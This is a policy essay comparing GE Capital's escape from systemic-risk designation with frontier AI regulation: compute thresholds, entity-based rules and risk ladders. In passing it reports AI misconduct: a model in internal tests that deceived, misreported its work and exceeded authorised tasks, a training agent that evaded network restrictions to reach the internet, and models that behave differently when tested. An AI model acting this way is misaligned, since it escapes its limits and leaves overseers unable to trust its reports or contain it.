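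The model in the worked example would be below the compute threshold in California and New York. Suppose a different company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has revenue of $600 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027. California would classify it as a large frontier developer in 2027 but not in 2028. Splitting into subsidiaries would not help it avoid the classification, because the law combines the revenue of affiliated companies.

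In 2028 the company would still be a frontier developer with lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. On a plain reading of the law, deleting the model would not change this, because the company would still have trained it. California has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal, so the company could not escape its duties by showing that the model was harmless.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A developer that met this test could never have stopped meeting it, because total past spending cannot fall. Later switching the test to annual revenue let developers leave the law's coverage, but only by becoming smaller businesses.

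### Compute and commercial paper

GE Capital could cut its commercial paper by repaying it as it fell due, but an AI developer cannot reduce the compute already used to train a model. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, further training can only raise that figure.

GE Capital's commercial paper was itself a source of danger, so repaying it made the company safer. Training compute, by contrast, does no harm itself. Regulators use it because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. So a developer can make a model safer without changing its compute, or replace it with one that took less compute but is nearly as capable.

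The fixed number has some advantages for regulators. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one can yet test what the model can do. The developer also cannot reduce it just before a reporting date, as a company can reduce its commercial paper.

Regulators depend on developers' own compute estimates. The Commission accepts a margin of error of up to 30%, so a company could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which groups including The Future Society argue that the most demanding duties are based on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the ones about compute.

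## Whether AI developers would reduce risk to escape designation

GE gave up most of GE Capital because staying designated was expensive, it knew what the Council objected to, it could sell the source of the risk and keep its main business, and regulators could check the result. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, only partly meet these conditions. The rules in force in 2026 give them reasons to add safeguards but little reason to build or sell models that are less capable.

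### What classification costs a developer

The most visible cost under the EU AI Act is the fine, and leaving the systemic-risk class would not lower its maximum. The Commission can fine providers of any general-purpose model for breaking the rules, whether or not the model is in that class. For a developer with €30 billion of worldwide turnover, the fine could reach €900 million.

Classification itself is costly because of the extra duties it brings, such as testing and security. No developer appears to have published what these duties cost it. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had managed this alone and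 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

Leading developers were also doing much of this work before any law required it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that California, New York and the EU then began to require them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported, two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. If such a company left a legal class, it would save only the cost of what the law requires beyond what it would do anyway, which is probably small for a company of its size.

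Designation also cost GE Capital little until the Federal Reserve listed specific requirements with dates. AI laws could become more expensive for developers in the same way, but most do not yet require a particular level of safety. ARI, a US advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law ensures developers' safety practices are adequate to the risks. This is truer of the US state laws than of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks.

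A much larger cost may come from outside these laws. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using criteria the administration has not specified. ARI was arguing for a new federal law, so it had an interest in making the present arrangement look arbitrary. If the claim is right, a blocked release would cost a developer far more than compliance, and the developer would not know how to avoid it.

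### Knowing what to change

GE could tell from the Council's main objection which debts to repay first. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to stay out of the EU's systemic-risk class can plan to train its next model with less than 10^25 FLOP, but staying below that threshold does not always make a model safer.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) illustrate this with OpenAI's o1 model from September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a question before answering, and it did better with more computing time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

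Regulators could once estimate how capable a new model would be from the computing used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Caputo (2025) cited growing evidence that developers were moving away from relying on pretraining, which would weaken rules based on pretraining compute. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then give it more computing time for each answer, or run hundreds of copies on one task. The model would be outside the EU's systemic-risk class unless the Commission designated it, yet the system might be more dangerous than one built on a model above the threshold.

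Regulators could name the dangerous capability instead. Anthropic began doing this for its own models in 2023, setting capability thresholds in advance at which it would add stronger safeguards. It found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

Biology was the clearest example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high, because answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. The company added that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

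GE Capital had no published threshold to aim for either, but it could check every day whether its outstanding commercial paper had fallen. A developer that weakened a model's biology skills could not be sure how much risk it had removed, and a regulator might be no more certain.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, rules based on dangerous capabilities also give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, if the law applies only once a developer has found them. GE Capital, by contrast, could not have avoided designation by failing to count its debts.

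### Giving up what the company sells

GE was leaving a business whose returns it found hard to sustain, whereas frontier AI developers are in a fast-growing one. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece written shortly before the IPO, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew roughly 14-fold in a year. After its first day of trading, in November, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). GE's share price rose when it announced that it would leave finance, but Anthropic's would presumably fall if it said it would stop building leading models.

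A less capable model would also slow the developer's own work. Claude now writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

Developers can still give up some dangerous capabilities with less loss of revenue than others. Few paying customers need help with a biological weapon, so a developer loses little by refusing it. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also lists access controls that exempt trusted users from these filters, testing for ways around the filters, and security measures. The policy does not list removing the knowledge from the model as a protection against this threat. A developer could do that by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which would be harder for someone who stole the model to undo than a filter.

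Cyber skills are harder to give up because defenders pay for them too. A model that can find a flaw in a company's software can help the company fix it or help a criminal exploit it. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find new security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI still released the model, but it limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

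The ability to work alone is harder still to give up, because it is a large part of what customers want from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf). OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but withheld it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do.

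Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", which is stopping before a task is finished. But a more persistent model may also be more likely to use a tool or service without permission. GE could sell its property loans without affecting its jet engine business, but OpenAI was trying to reduce a fault that came with an improvement it wanted.

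OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will give up a release for safety, but that evidence is limited. No law appears to have required the decision. The model's faults would also have annoyed customers, since few people want an agent that misreports its work, so the decision does not show whether OpenAI would withhold a model with a dangerous skill that customers wanted. OpenAI also gave up only one version. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company is still refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6.

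OpenAI made a more costly decision that same month. On 20 September an agent in training, which should have had no internet access, got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and its legal status had not changed.

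Anthropic's chief executive also wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He is not a neutral judge of this, and the company grew very quickly over the same period.

In all these cases, the developers kept the model but limited who could use a capability, or when. There is much less evidence of developers avoiding classification itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies may have an incentive to keep their models just below a compute threshold, but they cite no company that has done so. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a model below the EU's threshold, or kept one out of the EU, to avoid systemic-risk classification.

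This kind of avoidance would be hard to detect. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers have good commercial reasons to make them anyway, and outsiders rarely know exactly how much computing went into a model. Bertuzzi expected that tens of models would soon cross the EU's threshold, which suggests that few developers see it as a barrier.

### Checking the change

The Federal Reserve had examiners at GE Capital, and the company regularly reported its commercial paper. AI regulators depend much more on what developers tell them, including how much compute they use.

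Even an honest estimate depends on what the developer counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some earlier proposals, such as leaving out repeated computations and abandoned versions, would let developers hide much of their work from oversight. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, continues the training in two different ways with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, and keeps the better result. The whole project took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but leaving out the abandoned version reduces the total to 9 × 10^24, which is below it.

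Capabilities are harder to check than compute. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic warned investors that Claude may change its behaviour when it detects or infers that someone is testing it. If a model fails to help with an attack in a regulator's test, the regulator therefore has to ask whether the model lacks the skill or did not show it. Examiners at GE Capital did not have this problem, because commercial paper does not change under examination.

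Outsiders with access to a developer's internal systems can learn more. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave six external researchers about the same access as an employee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and it suggests that outside evaluators can reach conclusions a company might not have advertised. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, whereas GE Capital could not refuse the Federal Reserve's examiners.

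The Korea Times piece suggests using securities law instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many companies must have an independent auditor verify them. A similar rule for critical safety controls would make access and audits compulsory, but only for developers with publicly traded shares. Auditors would also first need reliable ways to test the controls.

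### Competition and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, worked a little like designation. If a model crossed a certain level of capability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, and it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

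Anthropic's reasons were that it could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. In its July 2026 policy, it put more weight on competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

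The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had dramatically sped up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as long as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
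- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until it at least matches them.

This leaves out what may well be the most common case, where a competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case too but does not promise one.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing its policy change openly and in advance. But he argued that the company had broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later. ARI claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years.

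The episode shows how much weight a developer puts on keeping up with competitors. Anthropic had the strongest public commitment of this kind and gave it up before reaching the levels where compliance would have been most expensive. But the episode does not show how Anthropic would respond to a legal classification, because Anthropic wrote the policy itself and could rewrite it. GE had no such power over its designation.

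Many of the lenders that took over GE's customers had safer funding, so the financial system gained from the change. But if a careful AI developer leaves the frontier, its customers may go to a developer with weaker safeguards.

A rule that bound every leading developer would answer much of Anthropic's objection. Anthropic wrote that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers. The rule would also need a way to catch cheating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic's conditions for a worldwide slowdown include the participation of the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue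 at full speed.

Developers might also benefit from being in the systemic-risk class. The EU defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, so classification is close to an official statement that a model is among the best. To leave the class, a provider has to show that its model falls well short of the leaders, which it would not want customers or investors to hear. GE Capital did not have this problem, because customers could not infer the quality of its loans from its designation.

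Having its models officially classified as a systemic risk could also strengthen a developer's claim to government help, as some people thought designation did for GE Capital. Developers may need such help to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, found that security good enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. So far, government help is only a plausible incentive, since no developer appears to have said that it wants this classification.

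Reputation may encourage safety more than designation does. Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this was why they had chosen Anthropic. But reputation rewards visible good practice, and a developer can have excellent practices while building ever more capable models.

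### Rules for models, companies or levels of risk

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should classify companies rather than models. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that spending by the leading companies changes more slowly than the technology does, so lawmakers would need to revise the threshold less often. The rules could also cover risks that do not come from a particular model, such as careless staff vetting or poor protection of secret training methods.

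They compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs, by contrast, do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time. AI products change constantly, like financial ones, and one model can help to build or monitor others.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also address two objections. A developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat linked companies as one, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. They worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies that spend much less, which a rule for large developers would miss. They accept that such a rule might then be inadequate, but think it would still be necessary.

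Their design could improve safety in many ways, but it would not work as designation did for GE. A developer could escape designation only by cutting its research spending below $1 billion, which would mean leaving the frontier. Money spent on making new models safer might even count towards that total. In GE Capital's case, the Council looked at how much damage the company's failure would do, which GE could reduce by changing its funding as well as its size.

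A third design would scale duties up or down with risk. Anthropic's public but nonbinding goals include publishing proposals for such a "regulatory ladder." The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a government body develop an adaptable definition of frontier models based on the capabilities the laws are meant to address.

The lowest step of such a ladder might require a developer to publish a safety plan, the next might require outside testing, and the highest might require protection against theft by foreign governments. A developer that could show its model gave no real help with biological weapons might move from the highest step to the middle one. It would have a reason to make each improvement. Designation gave GE Capital no reward for partial progress, so a ladder could work better in this respect.

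| Design | What usually brings a developer in | What would reduce its duties | How close it is to the GE case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for models, as in the EU | A model's training compute | Replacing the model with one below the line | Clear target, but only loosely tied to danger |
| Rules for companies | Yearly spending on AI research | Spending less | Covers the whole company, but a safer developer stays in |
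| Duties that follow risk | Evidence or a presumption of danger | Evidence that the danger has fallen | Closest, if outsiders can check the evidence |

The nearest match to GE's case would combine the last two designs. The rules would cover a whole company, as designation did, and the company's duties would depend on how much harm its models could do. A developer would start on the highest step and move down only by giving evidence that outsiders could test. This would remove the incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that had not looked would stay on the highest step. The Council did something similar when it assumed that GE Capital was in distress.

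The weakness of a ladder is that it depends on measurement. If Anthropic cannot tell whether its own models have crossed a threshold, a regulator would struggle to decide which step a developer belongs on. Developers could also train models to do well on the regulator's tests. Until testing improves, the regulator would have to rely on judgement, as the Council did, and developers would face the same uncertainty about how much they had to do.

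Some people want the industry to help run the system. An article on the legal site Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, modelled on those in finance, that US executive branch officials are considering. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and they could appeal against its decisions to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Such a body might revise the steps of a ladder faster than Congress could. But companies could write easy rules for themselves, so the article recommends carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor.

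Amodei's five principles for legislation rely less on developers wanting to escape designation. They are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the design of their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. A speed limit would apply to every covered developer, however safe, so it would not reward a developer for becoming less dangerous. But it would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, which Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its pledge.

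### Selling a model that can be copied

When GE sold a truck loan, it no longer held that loan. An AI developer that sells a model's weights can keep a copy, because the weights are a computer file, and then two companies have the dangerous model instead of one.

Selling a model would reduce the risk only if the developer deleted its own copies and the buyer could keep the model safer. For example, a developer could transfer a model with strong cyber capabilities to a government laboratory with tighter security and keep selling a weaker one. The laboratory's security would play the same role as the buyers' more stable funding in GE's sales.

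It would be hard to prove that the developer had deleted every copy of a model. A regulator can check who owns a loan because the borrower has to know whom to pay, but nobody outside the company needs to know where the copies are. Logs of who had opened or moved the file would help, but someone could have made a copy that was not logged.

A model can also leave its developer's control through theft of its weights, which Anthropic's policy treats as one of the main ways a model could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the most capable models will probably need security that can resist well-funded attackers, a lower level than the one RAND considered impossible for now. GE did not face a similar risk of someone stealing its commercial property loans and using them to cause a financial crisis.

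Even after deleting a model completely, the developer would still know how to rebuild it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that secret training methods can be dangerous in themselves, because a foreign government that stole them could build powerful models. A developer that wanted to match GE's exit would therefore also have to promise not to retrain the model, and let someone check that it kept the promise. Caputo notes that regulators can track large pretraining runs by the resources they use, which would help as long as developers need such runs to build a dangerous model.
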